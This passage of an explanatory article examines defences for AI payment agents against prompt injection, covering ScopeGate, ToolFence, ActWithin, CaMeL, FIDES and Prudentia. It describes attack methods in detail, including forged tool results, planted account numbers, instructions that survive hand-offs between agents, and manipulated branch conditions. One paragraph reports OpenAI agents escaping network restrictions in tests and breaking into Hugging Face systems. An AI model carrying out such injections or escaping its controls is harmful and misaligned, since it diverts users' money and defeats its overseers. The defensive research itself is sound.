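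In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three products. All three had a capability gate, and none checked the values of each call by default:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph, which developers use to build agents, look up the tool the model named, usually check the format of its arguments, and run it.
- LlamaIndex, a similar framework, checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values.
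- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment functions, lets developers restrict the available actions and the key's permissions. Within those bounds it forwards the amount, customer and payment identifier that the model supplied.

To demonstrate the gap, he gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting that a merchant's payout account be changed to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a mock system. A test with LlamaIndex had the same result. He read the Stripe toolkit's code but didn't test it, and Stripe's servers may run further checks. He doesn't call any of this a software vulnerability, since developers can add a check or require human approval. The products may also have changed since June.

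In his companion benchmark, which presents the injected action as a step in the user's task, twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call 60.3% of the time on average, and fifteen flagship models did so 18.9% of the time.

### How ScopeGate decides

ScopeGate, the check that Mellafe Zuvic built, runs after the model and before the tool. For each call it goes through these steps:

1. It rejects any tool that the policy doesn't list.
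2. It compares each restricted value, such as the payout account, with a list of permitted values.
3. For a payment or refund, it requires a finite amount between zero and a ceiling.
4. Where the policy demands one, it requires an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a payment service recognize a repeated request.
5. It allows the call if every step has succeeded, and treats any error as a refusal.

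The third step fixes a mistake in an early prototype, which checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. That comparison is always false for NaN ("not a number"), a special value in software, so an amount of NaN got through. The current version checks whether the amount is inside the range, and NaN fails that check.

ScopeGate rejected all 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic wrote to slip past it using tricks such as look-alike letters and wrong data types. He then let an attacking model try 40 times, giving it the reason for each refusal. The model produced 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate rejected them all. In payment tests with three other models, each model attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and none of the payouts succeeded.

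ScopeGate refused none of the ten harmless calls in the test, which is consistent with a true false-refusal rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). The small sample is less of a problem than the choice of calls, which used values that the policy already permitted. ScopeGate would block a payment to an honest new supplier by design, and the test doesn't measure how often a business needs to make one.

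The published steps also cover only part of the table above. The ceiling applies to each call, and no step adds up earlier payments. The fourth step checks that a key is present but not that it is new, so the payment service has to catch repeats.

### The same attacks with and without a check

Uchibeke tested the same idea on a much larger scale. He replayed the prize-contest attacks on his fourteen models, once with the payment tool open and once with his company's fixed check in front of it. In the three configurations that restricted the payee, the models alone sent money to a forbidden payee in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, they did so in none of 69,297 runs, 25,370 of which still included a permitted payment.

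The runs aren't independent, since one contestant's session produced 67 of the 140 failures. Analyzed by session instead of by run, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.38%. The benchmark contains only attacks, so it doesn't measure false refusals.

One group of 103 attacks shows why the check has to consult its own records. Each contained a forged result from the bank's payee-verification tool that appeared to show the attacker had already been approved. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, seven of the fourteen models acted on the forged result at least once, paying a forbidden payee in 111 runs. The check refused because it compared the payee with the list and never read the conversation.

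### Who writes the rules

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the policy may come from a model, even indirectly, because the text that corrupts a payment could also corrupt the rule. But a person can't write a new policy for every request. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has a separate model write the rules from the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent reads anything else. If the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the payee named in a certain bill, the rules require the payee to come from that bill and allow only one payment. If an email then gives a different account number, a payment to that account fails the check, even though the tool and the amount are right. A second payment to the original payee would also fail.

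On AgentDojo, a widely used prompt injection benchmark, ToolFence cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0% for agents running Qwen3-max. Their task completion rate without attacks fell by 2 percentage points. If a legitimate step has no rule, an isolated model can add one during the task, which makes ToolFence more flexible than ScopeGate but gives some authority back to a model.

ToolFence also depends on identifying which words are the user's. When a conversation grows too long, agent software replaces older messages with a model-written summary, a process called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted this summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded. The paper also tested a case in which a user states her landlord's account and later asks the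 agent to pay the rent, while an attacker's notice gives a different account as plain data. Rules derived from the summary permitted the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. Rules derived from the user's own messages never permitted that account.

Freezing the rules at the first request would avoid this, but agents then completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when the software wrote new rules for each request. Fei and colleagues instead authenticate each user message when it arrives and show the rule-writing model only those messages, word for word. No attacker action succeeded in 40 attacked runs.

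They also prove a limit for any check that sees only text and not who wrote it. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the check accepts a value from a legitimate record and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV is again the total variation distance, here between what the check reads in the two cases. If the forgery looks exactly like the real thing, TV is zero, and the check accepts both equally often.

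Matching a payment to a bill therefore doesn't show that the bill is genuine. In an example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another system that reviews agents' actions, the reviewer should allow a payment of €156.90 because the payee and amount match the electricity bill the user named. They would also match if the bill were forged. To detect the forgery, the reviewer would need a second record, such as the electricity company's account number from an earlier contract, or proof of who sent the bill.

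### When the trusted record arrives too late

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a batch of payments that may change after the owner approves it. For each payment, she approves the original account and one alternative, and sets a limit *q* on how many payments may switch to the alternative. She later settles on one version of the batch, but the payments fall due before the checking code can verify which one. A manipulated agent holds valid permissions for every version and can mix them.

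ActWithin adds a counter that lets at most *q* payments go to alternative accounts. A payment counts as wrong if it doesn't belong to the version the owner chose. If payment *i* has the amount $a_i$ in its original form and $b_i$ in its alternative form, the worst total of wrong payments is

$$D_q = \max_{\substack{I \cap J = \varnothing \\ |I| \le q,\ |J| \le q}} \left( \sum_{i \in I} a_i + \sum_{j \in J} b_j \right)$$

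Here *I* contains the payments that should have switched but went to the original account, and *J* contains the payments that switched when they shouldn't have. *I* has at most *q* members because the owner's version switches at most *q* payments, and the counter limits *J* to *q* members too. If switching changes only the account, $D_q$ is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments, or of the whole batch if it has fewer than 2*q*.

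Zheng and colleagues prove that no check can do better under the same conditions. The code has to accept every approved version, since any of them might be the current one. If the agent submits a complete but outdated version, the code receives the same input as it would if that version were current, so it has to let the payments through.

The bound assumes that one trusted system processes every payment and updates the counter in the same step, that the attacker can't forge signatures or alter the counter, and that the owner approved all the alternatives beforehand. It applies only while the code can't tell which version is current. If every payment can wait until the code can tell, the worst-case total is zero.

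### Four invoices

Suppose the importer owes four suppliers $6,000, $2,500, $2,000 and $1,500. She has verified a second account for each and allows one switch. The supplier with the largest invoice then moves to its second account, but the invoices fall due before the payment code can confirm the move.

She could put a spending cap on the second accounts, but it would have to be $6,000, because the largest invoice might be the one that switches. The other three invoices also add up to $6,000.

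| Limit on second accounts | Wrong payments in the worst case | Total |
|---|---|---:|
| No more than $6,000 | $6,000 to the old account, and $2,500, $2,000 and $1,500 to second accounts | $12,000 |
| No more than one payment | $6,000 to the old account and $2,500 to a second account | $8,500 |

With the cap, the agent can misdirect the whole batch. The counter protects $3,500 of it. If the $6,000 invoice could wait for confirmation, the most the agent could misdirect would fall to $4,500, the sum of the two largest remaining invoices, regardless of which supplier had moved.

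The importer approved all these accounts. An attacker profits only if he controls one of them, perhaps an old account that a supplier has abandoned. If the money went to a supplier's other account, the importer may be able to recover it. The formula includes the full amount in either case.

### How much the counter helps

The main experiment is a calculation that uses no language models. Zheng and colleagues took 356,613 amounts from AMLSim, IBM's simulated transaction data, and 1,980 from a set of payment test scenarios. They compared the counter with the tightest single spending cap that would still let every approved version through. In batches of 16 to 64 payments, where a quarter of the payments could switch, the counter reduced the worst total by 16.2% to 16.9% on the first data set and by 10.1% to 12.5% on the second.

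The benefit shrinks in other settings. It was 1.3% on the AMLSim amounts with one permitted switch in a batch of 64, and it disappears when half or more of the payments may switch. It was 2.7% on the scenarios' original batches with one permitted switch. The researchers widened the range of settings after earlier results showed small gains, and they describe the study as exploratory.

They also tested both controls with MetaMask's delegation contracts on a local machine, using eight payments and up to two switches. All 37 approved versions went through under either control. The worst total fell from 93,962 to 81,056 wei (the smallest unit of ether), or from 75% of the batch to 65%. Even the best possible counter leaves about two thirds of this batch exposed, so getting the confirmation to the payment code sooner would help the importer more. The researchers acknowledge that an ordinary counter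 with the same limit works equally well, and their contribution is the proof that no counter can do better.

### Reissued and duplicate payments

In ActWithin, each approved payment has an identifier and can settle only once. A copy of the permission keeps the same identifier, so it can't be used to pay again. A second identifier, for the invoice, can stop the agent from paying the same invoice to both the original and the alternative account. A failed payment doesn't use up its identifier or the allowance.

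Reissued permissions are riskier. If the importer signs a corrected batch whose counter restarts at zero, an agent that still holds the old batch can use the allowance twice. Zheng and colleagues therefore require old and new permissions to share one ledger, unless the old ones can no longer be used to settle payments. Their MetaMask test used a single signed policy, so it didn't cover reissued permissions.

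*LEANGUARD* cites an audit of the City University of New York, which lost $544 on a replaced check because somebody cashed the original before the university had stopped payment on it. An agent can also pay twice if a connection fails and it doesn't know whether its first payment went through. *LEANGUARD* reserves a one-time payment before sending it, so the agent can't send it again while the outcome is unknown.

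If a supplier bills the same delivery under two invoice numbers, comparing the invoices with the purchase order exposes the duplicate, because the second invoice brings the total above what the importer ordered. An identifier check would miss it because the ledger contains two separate debts.

### Invoices and product choice

Fixed checks work well for invoices because the importer decided what to buy, and from whom, before the agent read the attacker's text. An inflated amount does not match the order, and a new account number does not match the supplier register. The register therefore becomes the attacker's best target, because the code, like Closure, trusts any account entered there. In the LangChain demonstration, the attack changed a stored account and made no payment. A tool that edits the register needs a stricter check than the payment tool. The agent could propose a change, and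 the importer would confirm it by calling the supplier on a number she already had.

The other records can be wrong too. A record that a freight-rate report arrived shows little about whether the report was worth $180, because nobody can check it the way a warehouse worker counts pallets.

Shopping for a product is much harder to check. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), which tests agents in a mock online shop, the standard prompt asks the agent to find a good product in a given category. Code has no fixed value to compare "good" with. More detailed requests still leave the agent many choices. One task in *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of slow, many-step attacks, asks for a particular kind of T-shirt under $70 at the lowest cost. Without an attack, the agent saw prices from $13.71 to $59.99 and bought the cheapest shirt. The attack gradually steers the agent away from the lowest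 price. A check for the $70 limit would accept every price the agent saw, so a manipulated agent could overspend by up to $46.28.

Researchers can recognize a bad purchase because they know the right answer in advance. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in shops whose incentives conflict with the user's, and checks whether the agent bought the best product for the user from the full catalogue. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes an attack in which a planted review recommends a particular product, and counts the attack as successful only if the agent buys that product. The importer's payment code can't check purchases this way, because she is using the agent to find the right answer.

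She can turn part of the choice into a rule, such as accepting only the cheapest match from a saved catalogue, but the sellers wrote the catalogue and can still influence the result. The code can also limit such purchases to a small budget, and software that tracks data through the agent's program can limit which later actions the page's text can influence.

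## Separating the plan from untrusted data with CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a system called CaMeL. CaMeL decides which tools to use before it reads anything an attacker could have written, then records which values an attacker could have influenced. It allows or blocks a transfer based on where the account number came from, so nobody has to judge whether the surrounding text looks suspicious.

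### How CaMeL works

CaMeL builds on the Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023 by Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. In this pattern, a planner model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes instead to a reader model that has no tools. The planner refers to the reader's answers by name, as in "show summary 1 to the user", without receiving their contents.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes the flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his pattern. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to send an email, but the reader gets the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit the notes can substitute his own address. If the agent had a payment tool, the same flaw would let an attacker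 redirect a bill payment to his own account.

CaMeL fixes this by running the plan as a program and labelling the data:

1. The planner receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the reader, which has to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
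4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities. These labels record a value's history, and the policy determines what is allowed, whereas Hardy's capabilities granted permission themselves.

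A value that the program derives from other values inherits their labels. With only two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), the rule for a value *z* derived from *x* and *y* is

$$\ell(z) = \ell(x) \sqcup \ell(y)$$

where the result is U if either input is U. An attacker's account number therefore stays untrusted after the reader has extracted it, however neatly the reader formats it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a policy for transfers that amounts to

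$$\text{transfer allowed} \Rightarrow \ell(\text{payee}) = T \ \text{ and } \ \ell(\text{amount}) = T$$

The protection works even if injected text completely fools the model that reads it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a small formal language, that changing untrusted data can't change any value that the program tests as trusted. The paper also includes a CaMeL-style planner written in that language.

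### Paying Anna 40 euros

Suppose the importer tells her agent, "Pay Anna the 40 euros I owe her." The planner might write this program, which takes the memo line from Anna's last message:

```
payee = find_contact("Anna").account
reason = ask_reader("What is the money for?", last_message("Anna"))
send_money(to=payee, amount=40, memo=reason)
```

An attacker has taken over Anna's messaging account and written that she has a new bank account. An ordinary agent would read the message alongside her contact entry and might use the new account number. With CaMeL, the planner set where the payee's details would come from before any software opened the message.

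| Value | Source | What the attacker's message can change |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The importer's contacts | Nothing |
| Amount | Her request | Nothing |
| Memo | Anna's message, through the reader | The wording |

The money goes to Anna's old account. The attacker controls the memo and could use it to pass injected text to another agent that reads Anna's bank statement. A cautious policy would therefore restrict the memo too.

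If Anna's contact entry has no account number, the planner may write a program that looks for one in her messages. CaMeL then labels the number untrusted, and the policy blocks the transfer even if Anna really has changed banks, because the label shows only where the number came from.

Each data source has to be labelled correctly. A contact list that only the importer edits should be labelled trusted, but one that her phone fills in from incoming messages shouldn't, because an attacker could add an entry under Anna's name. When Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues tested a similar system, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), they labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in their benchmark targeted it. The developer of a real payment agent can't do this, because they don't know which fields future attacks will target.

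### Paying the bill in a file

"Pay the bill in this file" is a harder request, because the importer wants the file to determine the payment. The account number and amount come from an untrusted source, so the policy above would block every legitimate bill. The policy needs an exception, but each possible exception has a drawback.

The interpreter can prompt the importer to check the account number. The labels record which file supplied it, so the interpreter can show her the source without relying on the model. She still needs a genuine account number to compare it with, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that users tire of frequent requests.

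The policy can instead check a supplier register, like the payment checks in the previous section, but that doesn't help with the first bill from a new supplier. Or it can accept the risk up to a small amount, but then the importer is relying on a spending limit again.

FIDES can limit the file's influence. Its labels also record how much information an answer can carry, so a policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted file but reject free text. If the importer has eight suppliers, a policy could require the reader to pick one of them, and ordinary code would look up the account. The file would then contribute only three bits to the choice of payee (log₂ 8 = 3), and an attacker could at worst send the money to another of her suppliers. The amount would still need a cap or a purchase order to check against. Costa and colleagues left these fixed-choice answers out of the version they tested.

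An agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built this into Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. This works poorly for payments, because endorsing a file of ten invoices would also let the agent pay a forged one among them. Kolluri and colleagues preferred individual approvals for releasing private data, since whether to release it depends on the situation, and the same reasoning applies to payments.

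### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. It plants instructions in the data the agent reads, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

In the current version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used a little under three times as many tokens. The security of the solved tasks follows from the design, provided the labels and policies are correct.

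Nikolaou and colleagues got a lower score with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Without any attacks, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, including 6 of the 16 in banking, and refused the plan in another six banking tasks. A stronger planner would make fewer mistakes and might find a permitted way to do some of the refused tasks, but it can't find one for paying a bill whose account number appears only in the file.

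FIDES gives the planner more freedom than CaMeL does. The planner chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, but the system hides untrusted results behind variable names. The planner may open a variable, but from then on the system treats everything it proposes as untrusted and blocks actions such as transfers. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and a basic agent on GPT-4o, each with and without policy checks. The attack counts cover all four settings and leave out cases that the benchmark misjudged.

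| Agent | Successful attacks | Banking tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 98.8% |
| Basic agent with checks | 0 | 37.5% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 65.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 52.5% |

The checks stopped every attack, but FIDES completed only about half of the banking tasks. Banking suits this approach badly because in 7 of the 16 tasks (44%), the planner has to see the data before it can choose the next action, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Costa and colleagues found that many of the failed tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also the problem with the importer's bill.

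One success shows that a permitted action can still be a poor one. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, without reading the untrusted description, which was also relevant, and changed the password. This broke no rule because the agent had used only trusted data.

### Approvals and costs

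Kolluri and colleagues consider it unfair to compare against an unchecked agent, because real products often ask a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. Prudentia tells the planner which labels and policies apply, so that it can plan around them, and requires the planner to justify opening untrusted data. The table gives their AgentDojo results with GPT-5.

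| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

People should give each request more attention when there are fewer of them. But no people took part in the experiment. The researchers assumed that a person would approve every request in a completed task and stop every attack, which is optimistic given the studies of permission prompts described earlier.

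Planning this carefully costs more. On GPT-4o, an average banking task cost about 0.4 cents for a basic agent with labels, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. The difference hardly matters for a payment like Anna's 40 euros. But the median x402 payment is about half a cent, so planning each one separately with Prudentia would cost nearly eight times as much as the payment itself. To avoid that, an agent would have to cover many such purchases with one plan.

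### Simpler designs

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six designs, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six restrict what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. The table shows how they apply to payments.

| Pattern | How a payment agent could use it | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a menu, such as "pay this month's rent", and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
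| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading | Change the values in those calls, such as an account number |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each invoice and returns only a number or a yes or no | Falsify the answer for its own invoice |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles the reader's answers by name | Make an answer wrong |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | Make an answer wrong, unless a policy rejects its source |
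| Context minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt once it has become a structured order | Act through text that the model reads later |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. An action selector is enough for a tenant who only wants her rent paid, but the importer needs something like CaMeL when she asks for data from sellers she hasn't found yet.

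None of the six can show whether a seller's page is accurate, so a false claim that a cheaper product is out of stock can still make an answer wrong.

### Gaps found in 2026

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent passes a task to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with three connected agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent, summarized them and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary. The third agent treated the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, so its planner read the planted instruction and the agent also emailed the data to an outside address.

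The same thing could happen if the importer's coordinating agent passed an invoice summary to a separate payment agent. The payment agent would see an attacker's account number as part of a trusted request, and the transfer policy would allow the payment because the original label had been lost. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate is reassuring only for attacks like those in the benchmark, because an attacker who knows that labels are lost between agents can write instructions designed to survive the handover. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

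Conditions in a plan are another weak point. The importer might ask her agent to pay a supplier the balance once he confirms shipment. If he falsely confirms it, the money goes out early, even though the payee and the amount both have trusted labels. His message determines which branch of the program runs, without adding a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* demonstrates the same weakness with private data, where an attacker learns a secret from the branch the agent takes. CaMeL has an optional strict mode that applies the condition's label to everything inside the branch, which would block the payment whether or not the supplier's confirmation was true.

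Another limit of CaMeL is that its policies check one call at a time, while the program is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, translates the program into a diagram of its possible steps and checks every path before calling any tool. This allows rules about order, such as "never send money before looking up the purchase order". If a path breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of it and rewrites the program. CaMeLoT could express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo as rules to check before the program runs, including all five for banking. The other six depend wholly or partly on facts that only appear during the run.

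Planning in advance is harder for agents that operate a browser or desktop, because the contents of the next screen often can't be predicted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to such agents and describes this as a fundamental limitation of strict separation. Prudentia blocked every attack on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, where up to 61.1% of attacks succeeded against a basic agent. But the users in that test wanted only to post a comment or upvote something, which the agent could do without reading anybody's posts, whereas a shopping agent has to read product pages.

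### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. With checks outside the model, like those in the previous section, the system should stay secure even if somebody replaces the model with a worse one. A robust model makes fewer bad requests, but the security argument can't depend on the model being robust.

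The paper gives two reasons not to let a model authorize its own actions. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so the model would have to rely on its own interpretation. Its behaviour can also vary between runs and change when an attacker rewords the input. An explicit policy can be read and analysed, and narrowing it never permits an action that it previously refused. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this. In the shopping tests described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was misled by the false stock claim about three times as often as the model it replaced.

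A common objection is that a capable agent will find a way around its controls. The paper discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal tests, used a shared software-package service to escape network restrictions and break into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. It attributes the escape to routes that the controls didn't cover, and concludes that such controls need to be built better. That diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every route beforehand. The task is easier for a payment agent, which has fewer routes to money than those agents had to the internet.

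The paper reports unsolved problems with its approach. Nobody can yet verify that a formal policy captures what a user meant. Labels also spread, because when a model combines several sources, its output has to carry all their labels. If the importer's model writes a report from her supplier register and one stranger's web page, even an account number copied correctly from the register becomes untrusted. CaMeL reduces this problem by keeping values in separate variables, but that doesn't help once a model has mixed them.

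### The case for training

Developers who rely on training have made rapid progress. In the Gray Swan test described at the start, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 only 2.0% of the time. Training also avoids the refusals that caused CaMeL and FIDES to fail so many banking tasks. A well-trained model can follow useful instructions it finds during a task, such as a seller's guide to its ordering system, and can question a suspicious claim that a label-based policy would allow.

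Earlier trained defences did badly once attackers adapted to them. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in which attackers defeated a combination of two such defences 100% of the time and got past twelve others with similar ease. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, on an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Reworded attacks extracted a secret 32.5% of the time with SecAlign and 21.2% of the time with no defence. CaMeL-style isolation closed the gap. These results are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would do, but they are a reason not to judge a defence by the attacks it was trained on.

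*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) agrees with Pant and colleagues that no guarantee can come from inside the model. The recent rates make this argument less pressing in practice, but they don't refute it.

### What a low failure rate means for payments

Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He compares prompt injection with attacks on websites and databases, where a single success can expose everything. With a capped payment, however, one successful attack costs at most the cap, and card companies already operate profitably with some fraud.

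A payment company could estimate its average loss per purchase as

$$E = e\,p\,C$$

where *e* is the share of purchases in which the agent reads an attack, *p* is the chance that the attack works, and *C* is the most it can take. If one purchase in 1,000 involves an attack, 2% of attacks work and each takes $500, the average loss is one cent per purchase. A company could cover that with a fee. But attackers determine *e*, and they will publish more pages if the attack pays. If every purchase involved an attack, the loss would be $10 per purchase with exactly the same model.

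The value of *p* is also less stable than a test result suggests. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt worked 3.1% of the time in the Gray Swan test, and 15 attempts worked 20.0% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed in

$$1 - (1 - 0.031)^{15} \approx 38\%$$

of cases. The lower measured figure suggests that the successes are concentrated in certain scenarios, while others withstand repeated attempts. An attacker who finds a weak scenario can reuse his text there, and that text may work far more often than 3.1% of the time.

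A company can therefore use measured attack success rates to choose a model and to estimate losses on small purchases, as long as it watches for sudden increases in fraud. A low rate doesn't justify raising the cap. If an agent can send $20,000 to any account and 2% of attacks succeed, each attack costs the company $400 on average, and an injected prompt that works reliably costs it the full $20,000. For payments of that size, the account number should come from a source that the attacker can't write to.
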